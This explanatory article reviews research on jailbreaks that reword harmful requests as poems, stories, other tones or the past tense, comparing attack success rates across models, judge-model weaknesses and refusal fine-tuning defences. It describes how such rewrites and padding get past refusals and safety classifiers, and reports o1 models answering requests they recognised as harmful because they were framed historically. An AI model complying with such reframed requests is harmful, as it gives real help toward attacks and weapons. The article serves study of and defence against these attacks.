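# Stylistic and paraphrase attacks on language model safeguards, and the defences against them

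## What are stylistic and paraphrase attacks?

Stylistic and paraphrase attacks reword a harmful request so that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer it rather than refuse as it normally would. A stylistic attack changes the genre, tone or register, for example by turning the request into a poem or a worried plea. A paraphrase attack uses other words or another grammatical form. Both are types of jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have withheld. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, whether developers train it into the model or put it around the model.

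A harmless request is enough to show the idea. Someone who has spilled wine on a jumper could write any of these:

> How do I get a red wine stain out of a wool jumper?

> The claret leapt, the grey wool drank it in,  
> and now the sleeve wears evening like a skin.  
> What water, and what patience, and what care  
> would leave the wool as if no wine were there?

> Please help, I'm panicking. I've spilled red wine on my mum's wool jumper and she's home in an hour. She'll be heartbroken. What do I do?

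All three ask how to get red wine out of wool. That is the goal of the prompt (the text a user sends to the model), and the way it is asked is the framing. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from framing theory, which studies how the presentation of a fact affects people's choices. For example, people respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", although both describe the same outcome. The paper treats jailbreaks of this type as the same effect in a model, where a new framing changes the response from refusal to compliance while the goal stays fixed.

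The separation is slightly imperfect even in the stained jumper example, because the plea adds a deadline, which a good answer would take into account, and the poem never uses the word "stain". A model should still help with all three, and it should refuse all three if the goal were harmful, but often it does not. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests into verse by hand, and 62% of the answers they collected from 25 models were unsafe.

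### How a prompt becomes an answer or a refusal

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them. The vectors at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers.

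Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text. For every position, it gives each earlier position a weight, which determines how much that earlier position's old vector contributes to the new one. In the plea above, attention carries information from "mum" to the vector for "She'll", several words later. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this process to produce any answer, including a refusal.

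Since activations are only numbers, researchers can train a small classifier to read some property from them. This is a probe. The simplest sort, a linear probe, takes an activation vector $h$ and computes

$$w \cdot h + b$$

where training on labelled examples has fixed the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A positive result might mean "verse" and a negative one "prose". Some probes take attention weights as their input instead. If a probe does well, the information is present in the numbers it reads. Whether the model makes any use of that information when it refuses or complies is a separate matter, and a probe alone cannot settle it.

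In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge and varied body of text. Refusal training then teaches it to decline harmful requests. Developers may have the model imitate example answers, reward it for responses that people prefer, or use feedback based on a written set of principles. Sorokoletova and colleagues point out that all these methods train the model on examples of prompts and responses, together with a signal of which behaviour is preferable. A model's reaction to a prompt unlike any of the examples therefore depends on how well it generalises from them.

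Developers also put safeguards around the model. A lexical filter flags text based on the words or phrases it contains. A guard model is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Either can check the prompt before it reaches the main model, or check the answer afterwards. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards at the training, deployment and monitoring stages, so that one failure does less damage. A reworded request may therefore have to get past several safeguards. Checking the answer has one advantage over checking the prompt, because the attacker writes the prompt but controls the wording of the answer only indirectly.

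### Measuring success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that receive an unsafe answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of unsafe answers}}{\text{number of harmful prompts}}$$

Suppose a researcher sends a model 200 harmful requests in plain prose and gets 10 unsafe answers, an ASR of 5%. The researcher then sends the same requests in verse and gets 70 unsafe answers, an ASR of 35%. The increase can be reported as 30 percentage points or as sevenfold. When the baseline is low, a small change in it can greatly change the second figure. If the plain prompts had produced 5 unsafe answers instead of 10, the increase would have been fourteenfold, even with the same 70 unsafe answers to the verse prompts.

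An ASR also depends on what the study counts as unsafe. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, an early study of why jailbreaks work, labelled answers by hand as refusals, harmful answers on the topic, or unclear. Their example of an unclear outcome is a model that explains how to make a bath bomb when the question was about a bomb. When they gave GPT-4 harmful prompts in a simple letter-substitution cipher, 62% of the outcomes were unclear, 22% were refusals and 16% were harmful answers. Bisconti and colleagues, in the poetry study, used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They took the majority verdict of three language models and had people check a sample. Their definition of "unsafe" includes compliant engagement with a harmful request as well as usable instructions, and Wei and colleagues did not grade answers for accuracy. An ASR is therefore closer to a count of failed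 refusals than to a measure of harm, and rates from studies with different labelling rules are not directly comparable.

A success rate also means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. The most common threat model in this research gives the attacker few advantages. In the poetry study, the attacker sends a single text prompt with no second try, cannot change the developer's standing instructions to the model or see its weights or activations, and knows nothing about how the safeguards work. Anyone with a chat account can carry out this kind of attack. Wei and colleagues also restrict the attacker to a chat window but allow adjustment after each response, which can raise the success rate. Their best single attack on GPT-4 succeeded on 94% of 32 harmful prompts, and for every prompt, at least one of the 28 attacks they counted succeeded.

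The defender does not have this restriction. A company that runs its own model can read every activation, so monitoring the model's internal state is a possible defence.

### Neighbouring attacks

Several other jailbreaks also keep the harmful goal and alter the prompt. One kind appends a suffix, often gibberish, found by an algorithm that searches for strings that make the model more likely to comply. A filter can look for such suffixes because they look odd. Farzam and colleagues stress that a reframed request has no such oddness to detect, because it is fluent and plausible text. Ciphers encode the request, and translation puts it into another language, often one in which the model has had little refusal training. In role play, the attacker assigns the model a character who supposedly has no rules. Multi-turn attacks spread the pressure over a conversation, so that no single message has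 to look alarming.

These categories overlap. Wei and colleagues list replacing a sensitive word with a synonym ("pilfer" for "steal") alongside Pig Latin and Morse code as a way to obscure a request, though it is plainly a paraphrase. They also tested an attack called "poems", which got harmful answers to 12% of prompts from both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. This is little evidence of how well verse disguises a request, because the attack asked for several poems on innocent subjects along with a prose answer to the harmful request, and did not turn the request itself into a poem.

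Poems are the hardest to classify, because verse changes several things at once. In the Sorokoletova and colleagues dataset, the poems are on average 3.3 times as long as the prose versions and tend to replace explicit vocabulary with metaphor. If a model refuses the prose and answers the poem, the cause could be the genre, the missing explicit words, the extra length or some mixture. A story also adds a fictional frame. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that combines a short story with a literary analysis task, and describes it as adding fiction and a multi-step task to the change of style.

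Rewriting a request may also change its goal. The poetry study concedes that "minor semantic drift is inherent to versification". It checked that each machine-written poem still belonged to the same hazard category as the original, and discarded fewer than 1% of them. This is a looser test than checking that the poem makes the same request.

### Before chatbots

Before jailbreaks, researchers were already using rewording to attack text classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as positive and negative reviews. In 2018, Iyyer and colleagues fooled classifiers by changing the syntax of sentences. In October 2021, in *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues did so by changing style, which they define as patterns of word choice and syntax that are independent of meaning. They used text style transfer, the automatic rewriting of a sentence in another style, to make sentences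 resemble Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry and song lyrics. They tested the results on a classifier until its label changed or they had made 50 attempts.

The attack succeeded against three popular classifiers on 91–96% of film reviews and 58–90% of news items, but on only 31–59% of posts in a hate-speech test. Qi and colleagues guess that abusive words largely determine the classifiers' decisions in that test and are hard to remove by paraphrasing. If so, specific words protect a classifier as long as they survive the rewrite, and using a metaphor is a good way to remove them.

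They then asked people to read 200 of the successful rewrites of film reviews. Only 49.5% still expressed the original sentiment. In the rest, the classifier's new label was not clearly a mistake, so counting only the rewrites that kept the sentiment would lower a 91% success rate to about 45%. Today's language models paraphrase far better than the 2021 tool, but researchers who test reworded prompts still have to show that the rewrites keep the original request.

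Style transfer has remained in use since then, and *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) lists several techniques that use it to attack language-processing models. Jailbreaks differ from these older attacks in that they aim to bring out a harmful ability rather than cause a classification error. But a guard model is a classifier, so the older attacks apply to it almost unchanged. So do the two remedies that Qi and colleagues suggested for future work: training on restyled examples and changing the style of every input before it reaches the classifier.

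### Two explanations

Most later work explains jailbreaks with a pair of ideas that Wei and colleagues introduced in July 2023.

They called the first mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can follow requests in forms in which it never learned to refuse them. Their clearest example is Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the 32 prompts in plain English and to 34% when both question and answer were in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, stayed at 3%, but mostly because it could not follow the encoding, which left 91% of its outcomes unclear. The same explanation would cover verse if poetry is common in pretraining text and rare in refusal training, as Bisconti and colleagues suppose in the paper on tales.

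The other idea is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against one another. Wei and colleagues instructed models to begin their answers with an enthusiastic phrase, after which a refusal would be unlikely. GPT-4 then gave harmful answers to 22% of the prompts, compared with 6% when the opening was a plain "Hello!" Claude v1.3 refused every time in both versions. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) includes claims of an educational or research purpose in this category, because they appeal to the model's training to be helpful. An anxious plea presumably works in a similar way.

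Mismatched generalisation and conflicting objectives call for different repairs. If poems succeed because of mismatched generalisation, adding more of them to refusal training should help, at least against poems. More examples would not remove a conflict between objectives. Wei and colleagues trace that conflict to the training objective, which in the published method behind GPT-4's predecessors rewards preferred answers but also penalises the model for moving too far from its pretrained state. They also doubt that larger models will fix either problem, and they argue that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter cannot flag a harmful request if it cannot decode the Base64 or interpret the metaphor that hides it.

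The evidence for these two explanations is indirect. Wei and colleagues used them to design successful new attacks, but had no access to the weights or training data of the commercial models they tested. Nearly two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood. The categories also overlap. Bisconti and colleagues assign poems mainly to mismatched generalisation and tales to competing objectives, but grant that both mechanisms "likely operate simultaneously" in each. Because both labels can apply at once, they can be made to fit almost any successful jailbreak after the fact. Telling the mechanisms apart requires experiments that change the training or examine the model's internals.

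## How much does rewriting a request as a poem or story weaken refusals?

Most measurements of the effect of verse come from Icaro Lab, a group at the Italian company DEXAI that works with Sapienza University of Rome. In the poetry study of November 2025, Bisconti and colleagues ran two experiments on the same 25 models from nine developers. In the first, 20 poems they wrote themselves produced the 62% rate of unsafe answers. In the second, they had a language model turn 1,200 existing prompts into verse, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 8% for the original prose to 43% for the verse. The second experiment is the better guide to what a rewrite does, because the team published no prose rate to compare with the result for the 20 poems.

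### The two experiments

The hand-written poems are short scenes, in English or Italian, that end with an explicit instruction. The paper prints only a harmless stand-in, about a baker and a layer cake. Each real poem contains a request for help with cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, manipulating people, or getting an AI system out of human control.

Testing 20 poems on each of 25 models produced 500 answers, of which 310 were unsafe. The published success rates varied widely by subject, averaging 78% for the six poems on cyberattacks, 68% for the four on loss of control, 53% for the seven on CBRN weapons and 44% for the three on manipulation. The most successful poem worked on 21 of the 25 models and the least successful on six.

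For the larger experiment, the team used AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its 1,200 prompts are split evenly among 12 hazard categories, such as hate, privacy violations and weapons. Half are written as if by a user with some expertise and half as if by one without. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, turned the prompts into verse, following a fixed instruction and using five of the hand-written poems as style examples. The team then sent each prompt to every model once in its original form and once as verse, which produced about 60,000 answers.

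The exact rates were 8.08% for prose and 43.07% for verse, an increase of 35 percentage points, or a little over fivefold. The rate rose in all 12 categories, by between 25 points (sexual content) and 45 points (privacy), so the weakness is not confined to one neglected topic. For comparison, MLCommons's own jailbreak rewrites raised the rate by 20 points, from 20% to 40%, in the figures that Bisconti and colleagues reproduce. MLCommons used its own method of labelling answers, so the comparison only makes it plausible that verse works as well as purpose-built jailbreaks.

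The hand-written poems did better than the machine-written ones. Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, suggests in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that people are still the better poets. That may be so, but the two sets also contain different requests. The hand-written poems focus heavily on cyberattacks, where they did best. On CBRN weapons, which both sets cover, the gap is only 8 points (53% for the hand-written poems and 45% for the machine-written ones).

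Selection may also have inflated the 62% figure. One table caption calls the poems the "Top 20", and the paper does not explain the phrase. If the team wrote more than 20 poems and kept the ones that worked, the figure overstates what a typical hand-written poem achieves.

### Which models gave way?

The rates varied far more between developers than between hazard categories. The last column of this table gives the average of the published rates for each developer's models on the 20 poems.

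| Developer | Models | AILuminate prose (%) | AILuminate verse (%) | Hand-written poems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 9.9 | 72.0 | 92 |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 21.9 | 70.7 | 87 |
| Google | 3 | 8.9 | 65.8 | 88 |
| Qwen | 2 | 6.3 | 62.2 | 80 |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 6.1 | 52.2 | 75 |
| Meta | 2 | 8.3 | 46.5 | 70 |
| xAI | 2 | 11.9 | 35.0 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1.8 | 8.7 | 26 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 30 |
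| All | 25 | 8.1 | 43.1 | 62 |

A low rate of unsafe answers to prose requests did not guarantee a low rate for verse. Qwen's and Moonshot's models refused prose requests more reliably than xAI's did, but answered requests in verse unsafely much more often. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 hand-written poems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none.

The abstract's claim that verse was "up to 18 times" as successful as prose rests on a single model, Qwen3-Max:

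$$\frac{55.44\%}{2.93\%} \approx 18.9$$

The ratio is high mainly because its denominator is small. DeepSeek-Chat V3.1 had a larger increase in percentage points, from 8.81% to 76.71%, but its ratio was only about 9. Across all the models, the ratio was 5.3.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Anthropic models, is at the other end of the range. Its rate fell from 2.27% in prose to 0.60% in verse, or from about 27 unsafe answers to about seven, which is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5 nano's rate rose from 0.82% to 1.47%, which could be noise. The paper's title calls the attack "universal", but if that means it weakens every model, the table contradicts it. Even so, two of the 20 hand-written poems got unsafe answers from Haiku.

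In Bisconti and colleagues' study, the 13 closed models gave unsafe answers to 49% of the hand-written poems on average, compared with 76% for the 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Six closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic account for the whole difference, and the other seven also average 76%. Bisconti and colleagues conclude that closed models have no systematic advantage, which fits their broader point that the results depended on who had trained the model.

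The study's tables are a better source for its numbers than its text, which often disagrees with them. The text gives Claude models rates of unsafe answers of 45–55% on the hand-written poems, but the table shows 10–45%, and 55% is Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of *safe* answers. The text puts Gemini models at 90–100%, although one of them scored 75%, and it puts 13 models above 70%, although the table shows 12. The introduction gives "up to three times" for a comparison that the abstract gives as 18 times.

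### Is it the verse?

According to the abstract, "stylistic variation alone" can get round current safeguards. The experiment cannot establish this, because the machine-written poems are also longer and less explicit than the prose. Separating these causes would take at least two more versions of each prompt, neither of which the study includes: a prose passage with the same metaphors and length as the poem, and a poem that keeps the blunt vocabulary of the prose. According to the limitations section, the study does not isolate which part of poetic structure is responsible, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

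The instruction given to the rewriting model may also explain part of the effect. Bisconti and colleagues say they told the model to rewrite each request faithfully, without intensifying the harmful content. Sorokoletova and colleagues, from the same lab, later had the same model rewrite the same benchmark, and their published instruction was to mask the original request and ask for practical guidance. The two descriptions differ in some details, so the first study may have used another wording. If it used this one, part of the effect comes from deliberate concealment, which might work just as well in prose. Part may also come from a change of goal, since a benchmark prompt, for example in the hate category, need not have been a how-to question originally.

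Sorokoletova and colleagues removed poetic devices one at a time and found that no single device was responsible for weakening refusals. They attributed much of the effect to the absence of explicit words.

To calibrate their methods, they also built 20 pairs of prompts, each with a poem and a prose version of the same request, in the same four areas as the original hand-written poems. They sent these to Qwen3-14B and labelled the answers by hand. Seven of the 20 poems and six of the 20 prose versions got unsafe answers. On the AILuminate prompts, by contrast, the same model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 10.4% in prose to 46.9% in verse.

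Surprisingly, this model answered six of the 20 requests (30%) when they were written in prose. The paper does not say whether the pairs include the original 20 poems, and 20 pairs tested on a single model are weak evidence. But if the requests behind the original poems were similar, some of the 62% would have appeared in prose too, and we can't tell how much without a prose baseline for those requests.

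Knowing which feature of a poetic rewrite weakens refusals matters for designing a defence, though an attacker can use the rewrite without knowing. A developer who believes that verse is the cause will train the model to refuse harmful poems, which may do little against a prose request with the same metaphors.

### How much can 20 poems tell us?

Each model's score on the hand-written poems is a count out of 20, so one poem is worth five points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45%, or nine out of 20. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples:

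$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of poems and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.45$ and $n = 20$, this becomes

$$\frac{0.546 \pm 0.238}{1.192}$$

which runs from about 26% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 35%, with an interval of 18–57%, so the poems cannot settle which of the two is more vulnerable. They can separate the extremes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect score has an interval of 84–100%, and GPT-5 nano's zero has one of 0–16%.

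With 1,200 prompts, the interval around 45% narrows to about three percentage points either way. That precision is another reason to rely on the larger experiment, although the interval accounts only for random variation and not for the problems with the rewriting. The calculation also treats the poems as a random sample of all the poems someone might write, but the team wrote them to get unsafe answers.

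Running each prompt only once leaves another gap. A model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request and then answer it on the next attempt. If a poem had a 10% chance of success each time, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a model will probably refuse some poems every time. Still, the study did not measure the advantage a user gains by retrying, which would raise the low scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the most.

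### Who decides what counts as unsafe?

Three language models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, labelled the answers by majority vote. People reviewed the answers that a judge flagged as uncertain. All three judges were among the 25 models tested, so each voted on its own answers. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the verse.

As a check, five human raters gave 2,100 labels to 600 of the answers, about 1% of the total, although the introduction gives 5%. Bisconti and colleagues report "strong agreement" between the raters and the judges but give no figure.

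They also argue that their rates are probably a lower bound. This is hard to follow, because in the same passage they warn that LLM judges tend to label too many answers unsafe, which would make the rates too high. Elsewhere they take their prose baseline of 8%, well below the 20% that MLCommons reports, as a sign of cautious labelling. But the two figures come from different evaluations, and the models in one may have been safer.

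Errors by the judges would do limited damage to the comparison between prose and verse if they were constant, but much more if they varied with style. There is some evidence of errors that vary with style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four models built or trained to judge safety. They took 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them unsafe, and had a language model restyle each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. New human labels for the restyled answers matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the restyling had hardly changed how safe a person would judge them to be.

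Some judges changed their verdicts. This table gives the number of unsafe answers, out of 50, that each judge passed as safe.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

LLaMA Guard 3 did not miss more unsafe answers when they were rewritten as stories, but it wrongly flagged nine of the 50 safe ones, up from six. Padding affected WildGuard even more than style did. When Eiras and colleagues put innocent text before and after each answer, WildGuard classified all 50 unsafe answers as safe.

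A short calculation gives an idea of the damage. If a share $p$ of answers is truly unsafe, a judge will report

$$p(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - p)\,\text{FPR}$$

where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of unsafe answers that it misses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of safe answers that it flags. Suppose half of a model's answers are unsafe. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates on the original answers (0.12 and 0.22), the reported rate is 55%. With its error rates on stories (0.36 and 0.14), it is 39%. The model has behaved identically, and the measured attack success rate has dropped by 16 points.

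The poetry study used different judges and changed the style of the prompts, not the answers. An answer to a poem may still pick up some of its imagery or surround a harmful passage with literary commentary. If the study's judges shared the weakness that Eiras and colleagues found, they would have missed unsafe answers to verse, and the true effect would be larger than 35 points.

The judges could also err in the other direction, by marking harmless answers as unsafe. They seldom mistake a plain refusal for help, since they marked only 0.82% of GPT-5 nano's prose answers as unsafe. Vague answers are harder to judge. When a model comments on a poem's symbolism without either helping or refusing, a judge has to guess how much it has given away. The paper does not report separate agreement figures for prose and verse, which would show whether the judges guess well.

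The best check for judge error was in the follow-up on Qwen3-14B, where people reviewed the judges' labels for all the answers. The gap was still large, with unsafe answers to 125 of 1,197 prose prompts and 563 of 1,200 verse prompts. Judge error is therefore unlikely to account for most of the effect, at least on that model.

### Do smaller models resist better?

Bisconti and colleagues noticed that in some model families, the smaller models refused more often. The hand-written poems succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 nano, 5% against GPT-5 mini and 10% against GPT-5. Those rates amount to zero, one and two poems, so they are very weak evidence on their own. But the three models ranked in the same order on the verse versions of the AILuminate prompts, with success rates of 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1%, and that sample is large enough to take seriously. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better than the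 larger Claude models.

The paper offers two tentative explanations, both plausible. A small model may fail to work out what a metaphor refers to, and so be unable to supply the harmful answer. Or it may refuse by default whenever a prompt is unusual. If the first explanation is right, the small model is safe only because it does not understand the request, and the protection will disappear as small models get better at reading poetry. If the second is right, the model should also refuse harmless poems, which would make it a worse product.

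The poetry study counts both confused answers and deliberate refusals as "safe", so its data cannot be used to tell them apart, whereas Wei and colleagues labelled unclear outcomes separately. The poetry study also included no harmless poems, which could have tested whether a model refuses anything that looks odd.

Smaller models may not consistently resist verse prompts better than larger ones. The clearest comparison is between OpenAI's two open-weight models, which have their sizes in their names. GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to 23.3% of the verse prompts, compared with 8.9% for GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-32B also did worse than the flagship Qwen3-Max, at 69.1% compared with 55.4%. The paper claims that smaller Grok models from xAI did better, but Grok 4 Fast, the lighter of the two, had the higher rate in both experiments. Among the three Gemini models, the smaller ones did have lower rates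 on the verse prompts, but all three were within two percentage points of each other.

Differences in training seem a likelier explanation than model size. A developer may give each model in a family a different amount of refusal training, and a small model sold for high-volume public use might well get more. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the large differences between developers, which size alone would not explain.

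### Stories and newer models

In a January 2026 paper, Bisconti and colleagues reported that harmful requests placed inside short stories succeeded 71.3% of the time across 26 models, nearly all of which they had tested before. They give no plain-prose baseline for these requests either, and according to one table caption, the 71.3% comes from the ten most successful of their 40 prompts.

All the results for verse come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and most of their developers have since released newer ones. The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026), first published in the New York Times, is not evidence of a retest on newer models, although it says the researchers tricked 31 systems with poetic language. The poetry study tested 25 models, and 31 is the number in the same lab's later benchmark, which did not use verse.

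Anthropic responded in that article that Claude has several layers of protection and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". The poetry study does not contradict this, because the team used the models' standard APIs with default settings and did not test the additional filters and monitoring that a company may put around a finished product. Anthropic gave no figures for how many harmful poems its other layers would catch.

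Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to an update in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*. They again started from AILuminate prompts and rewrote them in five literary and scholarly styles, ranging from theological argument to stream of consciousness. Each rewrite also asked the model to interpret or analyse something, so the benchmark tests style and task together. Across 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.8% of the original prompts got unsafe answers, compared with about 55% of the rewritten ones. The rate for rewritten prompts ranged from 37% for the least effective style to 65% for the most effective.

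These rates are probably somewhat high, because the researchers told the judges to mark an answer unsafe whenever they were uncertain. But the same rule applied to the original prompts, and the judges marked hardly any of those answers unsafe, so the rule could explain part of the 51-point gap but surely not most of it.

The differences between developers have also persisted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate on the rewritten prompts, at 9.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 15.6%, GPT-5.4 at 30.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 73.2% and Gemini 3 Flash at 81.0%. The rate again did not consistently rise or fall with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini had a lower rate than GPT-5.4, but GPT-OSS-20B had a slightly higher rate than GPT-OSS-120B.

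Because the benchmark contains no verse, it can't show whether developers have taught their newer models to refuse harmful poems in particular. Results for one of the several models in both studies suggest that such training might do little to protect against other styles. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the machine-written poems, but to 25.5% of the prompts that Galisai and colleagues rewrote in other styles.

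## Do changes of tone, tense and register in ordinary prose have the same effect?

A request in ordinary prose can be anxious or hostile, ask about the present or the past, and sound casual or scholarly. Researchers report that changing these features also weakens refusals, sometimes with attack success rates above 90%. Many of those rates come from trying each request dozens of times, and many of the prompts used add a false reason to comply as well as a new style.

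### Eleven tones

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, took 512 harmful prompts from three existing sets and put each into 11 tones: angry, curious, desperate, fearful, flattering, compassionate, passive-aggressive, polite, sad, scolding and threatening. For each tone, they used a fixed template to put a stock sentence around the unchanged prompt, and had GPT-4.1 write a more natural version that worked the tone into the request. They sent both versions to 16 models, most of them open-weight, and used GPT-4.1 to label the answers.

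The natural rewrites generally drew more unsafe answers than the templates. The largest rise was on Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B model, which gave unsafe answers to 7% of the plain prompts from one set and 64.5% of the natural rewrites. Larger models were not always safer. On the same set, the rate for natural rewrites fell from 74% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 7% for the largest, but it was 19.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 63% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

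This table averages the published rates over the 16 models. The last two columns come from a separate breakdown by tone.

| Prompt set | Plain (%) | Templates (%) | Natural rewrites (%) | Average single tone (%) | Best single tone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 5 | 20 | 29 | 5 | 7 |
| HarmBench | 10 | 20 | 36 | 7 | 14 |
| JailbreakHub | 32 | 45 | 49 | 11 | 13 |

If the rates for templates and natural rewrites were averages over the 11 tones, the columns would be inconsistent, because an average cannot be higher than the highest value in it. Panda and Rai probably counted a prompt as broken if any of its 11 versions got an unsafe answer. They do not state this rule, but they describe the increase as showing that "at least one linguistic style" gets past the safeguards.

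The rule matters a great deal, for the same reason that retrying a poem does. With 11 independent attempts at 5% each, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{11} \approx 43\%$$

A model unaffected by tone that gave unsafe answers to a random 5% of prompts would score 5% on the plain prompts and 43% on the restyled ones, because each restyled prompt gets 11 chances. The real attempts are not independent, which would explain why the HarmBench figure is 36%, when the same calculation gives 57% for an average single-tone rate of 7.4%. A fair comparison would also give each plain prompt 11 chances, using 11 neutral paraphrases.

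Tone looks much weaker when a single restyled attempt is compared with a single plain one. On HarmBench, only the curious (13.8%), fearful (13.2%) and compassionate (12.2%) versions succeeded more often than the plain prompts (10.4%). Even with these tones, some prompts that had worked in plain wording failed. Of the curious tone's 13.8%, 9 points came from prompts that had failed in plain wording, so more than half of the prompts that had worked in plain wording stopped working. On JailbreakHub, every tone scored far below the plain prompts. The paper does not explain this gap. Restyling may have made those prompts less effective, or the breakdown by tone may use a different denominator.

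The ranking of tones is probably more reliable than the rates. Fearful, curious and compassionate versions ranked highest on both MultiJail and HarmBench, and the four hostile tones all scored below 5% on both. Panda and Rai suggest that models have learned to associate curiosity or vulnerability with people who deserve help. But emotion alone doesn't seem to be enough, because desperate pleading scored only 4.7% on HarmBench. Emotional wording can also make models refuse harmless requests, and *EmoRSS* (2026) is a proposed remedy.

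The rewrites may also have changed more than the tone. In the one example that Panda and Rai print in all 11 tones, the plain prompt asks what "I" can do, while the fearful version asks what someone else might do, and the compassionate version is similarly impersonal. A user worried about what others might do sounds less dangerous than one making plans, whatever the tone. Two people checked 400 of the judge's labels, but only for answers to plain prompts, so the check doesn't measure whether the judge's errors vary with tone.

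### Questions about the past

A change of tense had a much clearer effect, at least on the models of 2024. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. The stained jumper question, for example, would become "How did people get red wine out of wool?" They tried up to 20 rewrites of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

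The attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% when each request was given up to 20 past-tense rewrites. Repeated attempts explain part of the rise, but a single rewrite succeeded 57% of the time, so most of the rise remains when only one attempt is counted, a correction that shrinks the effect of tone. The attempts were also far from independent. If each had an independent 57% chance of success, 20 failures in a row would almost never occur, but they occurred for 12 of the 100 requests.

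With 20 attempts, the rate rose from zero to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from zero to 27% for Llama 3 8B. These rates are based on GPT-4's labels, but results varied with the judge. For GPT-4o, the rate was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge and 65% with a Llama judge.

Putting a request in the past tense changes it slightly, since a historian could ask the same question and want only history. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had the judge compare each answer with the original request, so a purely historical answer should not have counted as a success. The future tense succeeded less often, at 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so unfamiliar grammar does not fully explain the effect. They suggest that refusal training may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat history as more benign.

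Some evidence for the second comes from OpenAI's o1 models, which write out reasoning before they answer. In successful attacks, summaries of that reasoning often show the model acknowledging that the request might be harmful, but answering because the question was historical. The attacks succeeded for 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview, although many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much.

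Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested a defence by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They then attacked it with the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 2% of the training mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and refusals of harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3% to 6%. At 5% of the mix, the attack never succeeded, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. At 30%, it refused 61% of them.

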